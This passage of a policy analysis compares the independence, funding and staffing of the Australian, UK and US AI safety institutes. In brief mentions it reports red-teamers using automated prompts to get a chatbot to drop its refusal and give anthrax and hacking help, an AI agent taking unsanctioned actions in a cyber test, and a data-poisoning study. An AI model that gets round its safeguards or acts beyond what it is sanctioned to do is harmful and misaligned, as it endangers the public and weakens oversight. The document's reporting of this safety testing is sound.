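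The Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26* (2025) lists the institute's "structure and governance" among the topics of a hearing on 4 December 2025, two days after the government released the National AI Plan. At the June 2026 hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked Ayres why the government had not announced Conroy's appointment and why the institute had so much less money than its counterparts in the UK and Canada. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* reports that Ayres had no doubt that his department could give him "frank and fearless advice". Ayres added that the UK and Canadian institutes also sit inside their departments.

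Neither answer settles whether the institute is independent. The minister may ignore its advice, and because frank advice to a minister is usually confidential, the institute could tell Ayres everything it knew and still be unable to tell anyone else. The comparison with the UK is accurate but covers only legal form.

### Six questions about the institute

The released papers, the job advertisement and the institute's website only partly answer the six questions for judging how separate a body is from its department.

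| Question | What the documents show | What they do not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Head | A public servant at Band 1, in a post with no statutory protection | The length of the appointment and who made the final choice |
| Budget | Four years of money and a continuing amount afterwards, all of it given to the department | Whether the department can move the money elsewhere during the year |
| Staff | The department hires them under ordinary public service rules, including those on conflicts of interest | Whether the institute can offer higher pay to technical specialists |
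| Choice of work | Broad objectives set by the department; regulators can send requests | Who selects the models and who can stop a test |
| Publication | The National AI Centre is the main channel; the institute also has its own web page | Who approves a report, whether there is a deadline, and whether anyone must explain a decision not to publish |
| Power to obtain access | None in law; the institute has memorandums of understanding with AI companies | Which models it can test before their release |

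The government gave the $29.8 million for the first four years to the department for an "AI Safety Institute function". Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* lists the money under the Technology and Digital Policy Division, with Writer as the responsible official. A general manager who disagreed with the division head would therefore be disagreeing with the person in charge of the institute's funding.

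The department could, by itself, remove any visible protection the institute has on all six questions. The institute's staff may still have considerable freedom in practice. The two most important gaps concern what the institute works on and what it publishes. The department could fill both without new legislation by publishing its rules for selecting tests and approving reports.

The government has proposed a real change to the institute's access to AI models. Under its November 2026 plan for a regulator, companies that refused independent checks of their models could face penalties, and the institute would carry out the assessments from inside the department, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

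### Was in-house testing ready by 30 April?

In its November briefing, the department told Ayres that an "in-house testing capability for frontier AI" would be operational by 30 April 2026. The institute had already begun its monitoring and international work, but to test models itself, it still had to hire technical staff and buy computer systems under the government's procurement and security rules. The department warned that this would take several months and slow down over the summer holidays. In February it still expected "operational capability" from April, but this looser phrase could describe a branch that monitors and advises without testing models.

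Evidence from around the deadline suggests that the institute was running late. On 30 April, the date of the deadline, the MP Kate Chaney complained in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, that Australia had had no opportunity to test Anthropic's Mythos model, which the UK institute had already examined. That shows a lack of access, which is a different problem from a lack of equipment or staff. The stronger evidence of delay is from May, when ABC News asked the department when the institute would formally open and a spokesperson would say only that it would be "operational soon".

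By mid-July Charlton was describing the institute as "up and running". He said it was already testing frontier models "with technical partners" in its first month of operations, which implies it opened in about June. He didn't name the models or the partners, or describe any results. The institute's website lists the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber and signals intelligence agency, and CSIRO, the national science agency, as technical partners, and also mentions in-house specialists.

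The two research projects that Charlton described in more detail also involve partners. The institute is working with the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, on the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. The other project, which CSIRO leads and the institute supports, is about how people can check that highly capable systems do what they are supposed to.

Working with partners is a sensible way for a new branch to begin, but the department had promised an in-house capability, which would let the institute repeat a partner's test, challenge the result or investigate something no partner wanted to look at. Charlton's speech is reasonable evidence that the institute was taking part in frontier testing by July, about ten weeks after the deadline, but it doesn't show that the institute's own staff could run such a test without help.

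## How much freedom do the UK and US institutes have inside their departments?

The UK institute has had a good deal of freedom in practice, although no act of parliament protects it. The US institute belongs to an agency with its own act of Congress, yet the institute lost two directors between April and July 2026, and by August it had stopped publishing its assessments of AI models. Most of this difference comes from what each government has wanted from its institute, and little of it from legal form.

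### How the UK institute got room to act

The UK institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team in the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak's government appointed an outsider, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, as chair, and he reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. It remained a directorate within the department, much like a branch of an Australian department, so ministers could have closed it or replaced its leaders without asking parliament.

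They left it alone partly because Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had made it his own project. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," he told The New York Times in 2026, in an article that also ran in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. His successors have also supported the institute. Keir Starmer made its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, his adviser on AI in August 2025. Andy Burnham followed Starmer in July 2026, and that October his government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

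Leung's two jobs gave the institute's researchers a route to the prime minister that the head of the Australian institute doesn't have. They also mixed testing with promotion, because for about a year a leader of the UK's testing of AI companies also worked on plans that needed technology companies to invest. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked Leung for building up the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government wants companies to build data centres. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair.

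Hogarth, still the chair, can say things in public that a career official could not. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported that when Burnham reorganised the government's technology work in July 2026, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations. An Australian public service general manager who said this about her own minister's decision would be in trouble.

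The institute also recruits specialists from outside the civil service, and its staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, studied at Harvard and chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. People like him could easily find other work if ministers interfered with their research, which gives the government a practical reason not to interfere.

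The institute's staff are freer to leave than to speak about their work. They are bound by strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column that otherwise praises the institute for having no commercial conflicts of interest. The column adds that staff privately worry about the safety of new models and that many want the government to intervene more. Some secrecy is unavoidable when companies hand over unreleased models and the tests involve biological weapons. But it means outsiders can't simply ask the person who drafted a report whether the government softened it.

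There is no public sign that any director of the UK institute lost the job over a finding. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, left in 2025 for a promotion inside the department. His replacement, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and was appointed as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By September 2026 Henry de Zoete was director, and he signed the November letter to Burnham with a second director, Nate Burnikell.

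### What the UK institute publishes

The best evidence of the institute's freedom is that it publishes regularly. In April 2026 it released its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, which is fast for any part of government and left little time for officials to circulate a draft.

Its broader survey, the Frontier AI Trends Report, first appeared in December 2025 and drew on two years of tests. The institute had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* disclosed this, but added in the same sentence that "huge strides are being made". It also said the report was not meant to recommend policies. The department seems to have left the institute's findings unchanged while choosing how to present them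 to the press, and the institute left ministers to decide how to respond.

The letter to Burnham is a more dramatic example but less useful for judging independence. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote it on 29 November 2026, and the prime minister's office published it the next day. Burnham then quoted it to a parliamentary committee, including the directors' belief, which they called highly uncertain, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on AI principles in 2027, when the UK hosts the group's summit.

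The letter shows that the directors can give the prime minister an alarming message and see it published within a day. But the message also helped him make his case. A harder test would be a finding that embarrassed him, such as a serious flaw in a model the civil service had just bought.

### The move to the Cabinet Office

That example has become more realistic, because the UK institute now belongs to the department in charge of the civil service's use of AI. In July 2026, within days of taking office, Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that AI strategy, the adoption of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. At the end of November, the institute's website still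 listed the old department as its parent.

The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister and further from officials whose main job is attracting investment. Business and science policy went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, though the separation is incomplete because Narayan works for both departments. The Cabinet Office also has a conflict of interest, because it wants the civil service to use more AI. If the institute found a popular model unsafe, that would be bad news for its colleagues in the Cabinet Office.

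*Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that experts disagreed about the reorganisation. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called it "a big mistake" that would waste time. The institute seems to have kept working through it, and pre-release testing, major publications and new funding all followed within five months. Even so, a new prime minister had moved it to another department with an announcement, and he could have closed it the same way.

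### What the February 2025 change left out

The UK government used the same kind of power in February 2025, when it changed the institute's remit and replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. To support the new focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, the institute would start a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and work with the defence ministry's scientists. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

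That exclusion is hard to reconcile with the assurance from Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, that the institute's work would not change. Ministers had little reason to rule out work on bias unless the institute had already done some, in which case its work was changing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that researches the social effects of AI, said he was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly removed bias from the institute's scope. AI systems can already wrongly refuse someone a loan or a benefit because of bias.

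There is a reasonable case for the narrower remit. Other UK bodies, including the data protection and equality regulators, already deal with unfair decisions, but few organisations anywhere can test whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent. Specialists with secret clearances are scarce, so it makes sense to use them on work that few others can do. But the announcement didn't say who would take over the work the institute was dropping. It also included an agreement with Anthropic on economic opportunities, so the government narrowed the institute's remit on the same day that it announced a partnership with a company whose models the institute tests.

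### What happened to the UK's promised law?

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said a forthcoming AI bill would also make the institute an arm's-length body, which would have moved it out of his department and given it some legal protection.

Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported in September 2026 that the expected AI legislation had not appeared under Starmer and had made no progress under Burnham. The same month, parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill, citing the "scale and seriousness" of the threats AI poses to human rights.

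The government has answered with general promises. In October, Narayan said ministers would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She seems right. Narayan described legal measures that the government would only explore or consider, and none of them would have changed the UK institute's position.

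Backbench politicians have been more active. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill in September to ban the development of artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the non-profit ControlAI drafted the bill, and the ban would cover systems able to get around or disable human authorities. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, which this one lacks.

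In November, the House of Commons committee that covers business and science made a more detailed proposal. Its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, lists ten gaps in UK protections, including the lack of any legal power to examine companies' models. According to Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants an act in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator that could pause dangerous training or block a model's release. The regulator would be separate from the institute, which would keep supplying technical evidence.

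The debate has therefore moved away from Kyle's original promise to protect the institute itself. The committee mainly wants to put a regulator beside it, which Parliament could do while leaving the institute as a directorate that the prime minister can move, rename or close. At the start of December 2026, the institute had no more legal protection than when it opened.

### An American centre without a law of its own

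The US institute's parent agency, NIST, is more securely established. Congress created NIST's forerunner in 1901, and an act of Congress still sets out NIST's functions. NIST has spent more than a century measuring things for industry and government, which has given it a reputation that can protect an agency from politicians.

The centre itself has no such act. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* traces its origin to President Biden's executive order on AI. An executive order is a president's instruction to the government, and the next president can cancel it, as Trump did with Biden's order in January 2025. The Commerce Department kept the centre, but no law specific to the centre would have stopped the department from closing it.

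The centre sits below two political appointees, NIST's director and the commerce secretary. The president nominates the director, who must be confirmed by the Senate and reports to the secretary. An Associated Press story carried by the American broadcaster ABC News in November 2026 describes the centre as an "independent division" of the department. The centre has its own work, but no statute protects it if the secretary wants to direct that work.

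MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported in July 2026 that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants Congress to make the centre a permanent unit of NIST. Such a law would make the centre harder to abolish and could specify its tasks. It would protect the director from dismissal and reports from delay only if Congress included those protections.

### Changes under the Trump administration

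The effects of having no law behind the institute showed within weeks of the change of president. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. News outlets then reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss probationary employees as part of cuts across the federal government. A body little more than a year old has many such employees, and they are the easiest to dismiss.

In March, Wired reported that NIST had rewritten its agreement with the outside researchers who work with the institute. NIST removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and asked the researchers to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The UK and US governments had both changed what their institutes would do about bias within about a month. The UK government announced its change in a press release, while the public learned of the American one from a journalist.

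The institute was renamed in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. His statement suggests a bigger change than the centre's new list of tasks does. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the centre's main role as largely unchanged, since it would still write voluntary guidance, make agreements with companies and test models for dangerous capabilities.

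FedScoop is mostly right, but two of the tasks affect independence. The centre has to assess foreign rivals' AI systems, including whether they contain backdoors. This work is useful, and the government has an interest in the results. The centre must also help to resist foreign regulation that the administration considers excessive, so it has to defend American AI companies abroad while looking for dangers in their products. The head of the Australian institute has a similar problem, because her job includes helping to spread the use of AI.

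### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns became the centre's director in April 2026 and left within a week. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had once worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time.

A director's ties to a company he must test are a legitimate concern. But many of the people who know how to evaluate frontier models have worked for one of a few companies, and there are milder remedies than removal, such as keeping the director out of decisions about a former employer. If the Post's account is right, the removal looks more like a reaction to the dispute than enforcement of a conflict-of-interest rule.

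The dispute extended beyond one appointment. In June the US government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds for almost three weeks, until Lutnick, the cabinet member who oversees NIST and the centre, lifted the restrictions. If the centre had published a report on Anthropic's models that month, favourable or damaging, outsiders would have had good reason to wonder whether the dispute had influenced its findings.

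Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. He resigned in July, after three months, and the administration didn't give a reason. An official said the job was interim and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was looking at candidates for a permanent head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman became acting director himself and was still doing both jobs in November.

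Raman is a former dean of engineering, so the centre has a technically qualified leader, but an acting head with a whole agency to run has limited time to defend a small part of it. Earlier in July, the White House had started an initiative called Gold Eagle to coordinate reports of software weaknesses across government. Computer security is one of the centre's main subjects, but the centre was not among the named participants, although the Commerce Department took part, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

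Meanwhile the centre stopped publishing reports on how particular AI models performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. It had earlier published assessments of Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It can still publish other documents, such as its October guidance on misbehaving AI agents. The model reports may have stopped because of security, a shortage of staff or a political instruction, but outsiders cannot tell which.

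### Closer to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. Their account is plausible but unconfirmed, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Access to the prime minister has helped the UK institute, which gives the second view some support. But the UK institute publishes a great deal, so outsiders can compare what ministers say about AI with what the testers found. The American centre has moved closer to the White House while publishing no results, so outsiders can't make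 that comparison. The informality adds to the problem, because with a formal order Congress would at least know whom to question.

White House decisions about testing also affect other countries. In September 2026 its Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give new models to the UK institute until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* attributes this to Politico's unnamed sources. The UK institute's freedom from its own ministers did not protect it from another government's request, though it had early access to major American models again by October.

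Trump's Super Intelligence Force, announced in October, has so far had no visible effect on the centre's legal position. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, its other leaders include the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. None of the leaders it names comes from NIST. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the force will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies.

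The force will mainly produce a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. Clayton said it had 120 days, so the report would be due in early February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. The force will also review how the government learns of breaches and other incidents. It could recommend a bigger role for the centre, or recommend giving the work to the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, whose officials help to lead the force. Either recommendation might affect the centre more than the choice of its next director.

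### Is Australia's position the same?

The six questions about separation from a department get broadly similar legal answers for all three institutes. The answers about practice differ much more.

| Question | UK institute | US institute | Australian institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Two directors without statutory protection; an outside chair who speaks publicly | NIST's director is acting head; the last two heads stayed for days and for three months | A Band 1 public servant without statutory protection |
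| Budget | The government decides, and promised more in October 2026 | About $10 million a year | Four years of money and a continuing amount, which the department holds |
| Staff | Many specialists from outside government, under strict secrecy agreements | Small staff; some have left | The department hires them under ordinary public service rules |
| Choice of work | Ministers set the remit and narrowed it in 2025 | The commerce secretary set the tasks, some of which serve competition with foreign rivals | The department sets broad objectives; regulators can send requests |
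| Publication | Frequent and sometimes fast, but by custom | Still issues guidance; had stopped publishing model assessments by August 2026 | Mainly through the National AI Centre; approval rules undisclosed |
| Power to obtain access | None in law | None of its own; voluntary agreements | None in law; the proposed regulator could change this |

As Ayres points out, the UK institute also sits inside a department. That remains true after its move to the Cabinet Office, and it is true of the US centre as well. Ministers also handle some of the institutes' relations with each other. In May 2026, Narayan and his Australian counterpart, Andrew Charlton, signed an agreement on behalf of the UK and Australian institutes to share research and open the way to staff exchanges, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

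But his comparison leaves out much of what has made the UK institute effective. Its directors write to the prime minister, while Australia's general manager reports to a minister through three higher-ranking officials. The UK institute has a chair who can criticise a government decision in public, a post that doesn't appear in the Australian institute's published structure. The UK institute also has a record of publishing its own technical findings, which the Australian institute is too new to have.

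That record matters for a report like the hypothetical one about a model that could help someone disable a city's water-treatment plant. The UK institute's directors could take the draft straight to the prime minister's office. Officials might still ask for a delay, but companies and journalists now expect the institute to report on important models and would notice if it didn't. In the US, the draft would go to Raman and perhaps to the White House. The US centre has already stopped publishing model reports, so nobody outside would notice if this one were withheld. Outsiders don't yet know what to expect from the Australian institute.

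The UK institute is a fair example if Ayres wanted to show that an institute can do good work inside a department. It doesn't show that the Australian institute will, because the UK's advantages came from particular people and habits that Australia hasn't copied. The US centre is also inside a department, and it has had a much worse year than the UK's.

### Should ministers set the remit?

The case for ministerial control is that AI safety institutes spend public money, so the people who set their priorities should answer to voters. Somebody has to decide whether an institute studies bioweapons, fraud or biased hiring software first, and voters can remove a government that chooses badly but not a technical director. The House of Commons committee took a similar view in November. It wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, the institute to supply the evidence and a regulator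 to enforce the limits.

Control can also make an institute more useful. A minister who has chosen its priorities is more likely to read the results, and a government that trusts its testers is more likely to let them see secret intelligence. On this view, Kyle did nothing improper in 2025, because he was an elected minister who thought weapons and crime mattered most and said so publicly. Lutnick, appointed by an elected president, was likewise entitled to tell the American centre to study Chinese models.

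One objection to housing the institutes inside departments is that a new minister can quickly change the priorities set by the last one. In 2025 both governments renamed their institutes and changed their emphasis by announcement, without a vote in Parliament or Congress. Such changes can disrupt research that takes years. A team may have to abandon a test for one kind of harm after eighteen months of building it, and the specialists may leave. AI companies also have a reason to lobby, because a company that dislikes a line of testing can try to persuade a minister that the subject is no longer a priority instead of disputing the results.

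The democratic argument for ministerial control applies strongly to what the institute studies but only weakly to what it reports. A minister can reasonably decide that the institute should spend its year on cyberattacks. But she has no democratic reason to hide the findings, because voters need them to judge whether she handled the risk well.

In practice, a minister can use the power to end projects to suppress findings. If early tests of a model look bad, the minister can cancel the project before a report is written and call this a change of priorities. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau must by law explain publicly why it abandoned a project, but no act requires the UK or US institute to do so.

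## How do the three institutes compare in money, staff and technical work?

The UK institute has about 16 times the annual budget of the Australian institute and employs more than 100 technical staff. Australia has not disclosed how many people work at its institute, but the budget could probably pay for 12 to 20 technical specialists. The US institute's budget is much closer to Australia's than to the UK's.

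| | UK institute | US institute | Australian institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million (2025–26); another £120 million promised in October 2026 | About US$10 million (2026, press report) | A$7.5 million on average (2025–26 to 2028–29); A$7.9 million from 2029–30 |
| Total staff | More than 100; exact number undisclosed (2026) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; still recruiting in June 2026 |
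| Technical staff | Over 100 (July 2026) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Computing resources | Priority access to national facilities worth over £1.5 billion (2026) | Undisclosed | Own testing systems planned from late 2025; capacity undisclosed |
| Main published work | Frontier AI Trends Report (December 2025); tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra (2026); Inspect software | Assessments of Chinese models, until mid-2026; guidance on AI agents (October 2026) | Contributions to international joint tests |

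The UK figures are mostly official. The AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. An annual report from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, then the institute's parent department, shows £240 million for the institute, apparently over the four years from 2026–27 (DSIT, 2026). That would be £60 million a year, a small cut. In the autumn, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the extra £120 million, and *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade association, techUK, listed it again after the Budget. Neither gives a period, but over the same four years the extra money would raise the institute's funding to £90 million a year.

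The £1.5 billion for computing is the value of national facilities that the institute can use ahead of other researchers. The institute doesn't own these facilities or have that money to spend.

The US budget figure comes from The New York Times, which also reported in May 2026 that the UK institute had roughly 100 employees. That number probably includes only technical staff, because the institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams.

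Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources told its assistant minister in February 2026 that the department had received A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and would receive A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. In the press, Dudley-Nicholson reports A$29.9 million, including A$3.5 million in the first year, and Weatherall reports A$29.4 million.

The low first-year figure matters more than these differences. It leaves about A$8.8 million a year for the next three years, a better guide to what the institute can do now than the four-year average. It also means the budget will fall by about a tenth in 2029–30, before adjusting for inflation.

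### How big is the gap?

Dudley-Nicholson puts the UK institute's annual budget at $120 million without naming the currency. The figure is almost certainly in Australian dollars, because Weatherall converts the UK's £240 million to about A$460 million, and at that rate £66 million is about A$127 million. Dividing A$120 million by Australia's average of A$7.5 million gives the ratio of 16.

The ratio of UK to Australian funding depends on the year. It is about 14 if the Australian figure is A$8.8 million, and would be about 20 if the UK spread its extra £120 million over four years.

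Some of the gap is due to the difference in population between the two countries, so the table below gives the cost per resident. It uses rounded populations and the exchange rates implied by the press reports.

| Country | Annual budget | Population | Budget per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A$11 million | 6 million | A$1.83 |
| United Kingdom | A$120 million | 70 million | A$1.71 |
| Australia | A$7.5 million | 28 million | A$0.27 |
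| Canada | A$10 million | 42 million | A$0.24 |
| United States | A$14 million | 340 million | A$0.04 |

The UK spends about six times as much per person as Australia. Canada's figure comes from a budget of $50 million over five years. Dudley-Nicholson doesn't name the currency, and Weatherall gives the amount in Australian dollars. The original amount was probably in Canadian dollars, which would make only a small difference. Senator Pocock compared Australia with both the UK and Canada at the June hearing, but his point is much stronger for the UK. Canada's institute has a slightly larger budget than Australia's, but Canada's population is 50% larger, so its budget per person is smaller.

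Spending per person shows how much effort a country is making, but it is a poor guide to what its institute can do, because testing a model costs about the same in Australia as in the UK despite Australia's smaller population. Singapore spends more per person than the UK but has less than a tenth of the money.

The US institute published detailed assessments of Chinese models on a budget of perhaps A$14 million, so a small institute can do respectable work, at least on models that anyone can download. But the US institute belongs to a large measurement agency with its own statisticians and computer security experts, and Australia's industry department has no equivalent.

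### What does a testing team need?

The New York Times describes four of the UK institute's specialists trying to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. The chatbot refused at first. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, until it gave them a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

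Tests like these need machine learning engineers to write the attacking software, run it on cloud computers and keep records that someone else can check. They also need a biologist, because an engineer can see that the chatbot has stopped refusing but can't tell whether the recipe would work. For a hacking test, the equivalent expert is someone who has broken into well-defended networks for a living.

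Some of these people need security clearances, and the whole team needs a secure place to work. The AI Security Institute has published an incident report on an AI agent that took unsanctioned actions during a routine cyber test. On 1 October 2026 the institute described the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained. A new institute has to build these protections before it tests anything dangerous, and they cost about the same whether it tests three models a year or thirty.

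Human baselines are another expense. One of the UK institute's tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. At an assumed A$200 an hour, paying ten hackers to attempt it would cost A$40,000. Doing the same for twenty tasks of that length would cost A$800,000, about 9 per cent of the Australian institute's annual budget.

Studies of ordinary users can cost as much. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes a UK study of how AI persuades people that had more than 76,000 participants. If we assume A$5 per participant in payments and fees, recruiting them would cost A$380,000.

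The need for computing power varies more than the need for people. A company that lets an institute test a closed model usually runs the model on its own computers, so the institute needs little hardware. The median run of each of the two Astra models on the UK's Zero Energy network cost only a few hundred dollars. Large open-weight models cost more to test because the institute has to run them itself, and experiments that involve training models can cost even more. In 2025 the UK institute and Anthropic ran what Beaumont calls the largest study so far of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted material in the data used to train a model. Australia could not easily repeat a study of that size on its present budget.

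### How many specialists can Australia afford?

The Australian privacy regulator's budget gives a rough idea of what a public servant costs. IDM's *Funding Squeeze hits OAIC as Privacy Reforms Land* (2026) reports that the regulator has A$36.576 million and 175 staff for 2026–27, or about A$209,000 per person, including rent, computers and all other expenses. At that rate, A$8.8 million would support about 42 people.

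An AI safety institute will probably have fewer staff, because its specialists are expensive and its tests cost money. The estimates below start with A$8.8 million and subtract A$1.5 million for computing, outside experts and human baselines. They assume that non-technical staff earn A$130,000, and that pensions, equipment, office space and shared services add 50% to every salary. These figures are all assumptions because the department has published no breakdown.

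| Scenario | Technical salary | Total staff | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the staff are technical | A$180,000 | 31 | 16 |
| Two-thirds are technical | A$180,000 | 30 | 20 |
| Half are technical, on the UK's top rate | A$278,000 | 24 | 12 |

The salary of A$180,000 is roughly the top of ordinary public service pay below the senior executive grades. The third scenario uses £145,000 (about A$278,000), the UK institute's maximum for staff other than senior leaders.

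The UK institute therefore has a considerable advantage in recruiting, although it too pays far less than AI companies. Many of its staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars, and some describe their time there as a "tour of duty". People will accept lower pay for work they can't do elsewhere, such as testing unreleased models with some of the best researchers in the field. A new branch with a few specialists will find it harder to offer such work.

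The Australian department planned to recruit through its established public service procedures. Departments can sometimes agree to pay an individual more, but the released papers don't mention any special arrangement for the institute. EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) quotes Alexander Saeri, an AI governance researcher at the University of Queensland, who says the institute needs enough money both to attract scarce talent and to get the computing resources to test frontier models. On a fixed budget, spending more on staff leaves less for computing. Raising technical pay from A$180,000 to the UK's maximum without increasing the staff budget would reduce the number of specialists the institute could employ from 16 to about 12.

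Sixteen technical people might mean five machine learning engineers, four hackers, three people to run secure systems, two biologists and two statisticians. A team that size could cover one subject well, most obviously cybersecurity, where the institute has a strong partner in the Australian Signals Directorate. It could not cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control as the UK institute does, and losing one biologist would halve its expertise in biology.

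The institute also can't assign all its specialists to testing. Only one of its four teams mainly does hands-on evaluation, and the other three need technical knowledge too, or their advice to regulators will be out of date. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' job advertisement for the institute's head, *General Manager AI Safety Institute*, describes a branch that combines technical experts with policy, coordination and engagement teams.

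Salaries account for only part of the UK's advantage. If the UK institute paid 100 technical staff its maximum rate, with the same allowance for overheads, they would cost about £22 million a year. That would leave around £44 million for other staff, computing, contracts and grants, almost ten times the Australian institute's annual budget. The UK institute can also attract outside funding for its research priorities. It reports that by February 2026 its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, had 60 funded projects and £27 million from the institute and its partners.

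### What can a small institute borrow?

Software is the easiest resource for Australia to borrow. It can use Inspect for free, and the UK institute has since released another free tool, optstop, which repeats a test only until the estimate is precise enough. Stopping early is particularly useful to an institute with little money for computing.

In the international network's joint testing exercises, several countries get practice by running related tests and comparing their methods. The comparison can reveal problems that a team working alone might never notice. For example, two teams may get different scores for the same model on the same task because of a translation, a time limit or a disagreement about what counts as a harmful answer.

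Australia has taken part in exercises on general methods for testing foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses), on languages and on AI agents. Australia's AI Safety Institute credits the expertise of Australian researchers for the country's contribution, but its summary omits the tests they ran, the models they used and what they found. The exercises show that Australia has people who can work with foreign testing teams, but they are weaker evidence about the institute's own staff, because Australia belonged to the network for a year before it announced an institute.

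Domestic partners can supply people the institute couldn't afford to employ full-time. The Australian Signals Directorate already has cleared staff who attack and defend computer networks, and CSIRO has researchers and laboratories. The institute could use a CSIRO biologist for three weeks and pay nothing for the rest of the year. But partners have their own priorities. During a serious cyberattack on Australia, the directorate would need its best people, and the institute might lose them just when the government wanted to know whether an AI model was responsible.

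The agreement the UK and Australia signed on 25 May 2026 could help more than any of these. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says the institutes will share information about what frontier models can do, including in cyberattacks and cyber defence, exchange research findings, and work on better ways of testing. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* adds that they plan joint research, including on new ways to measure and manage risks.

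Its most valuable provision may be the one for staff exchanges. An Australian engineer who spent six months in London could learn how the UK institute builds a simulated network, sets up a model for testing and decides whether a surprising result is a mistake. Published reports leave out much of this. But sending two of 16 specialists abroad would take away an eighth of the Australian institute's technical staff, so the UK would ideally send people to Australia at the same time.

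Public accounts of the agreement give no number of exchanges, budget or start date. They also include no promise that Australia will get access to the unreleased models that companies make available to the UK. The agreement is a good basis for cooperation, but there is no public evidence yet of how much either institute has done under it.

### What can't it borrow?

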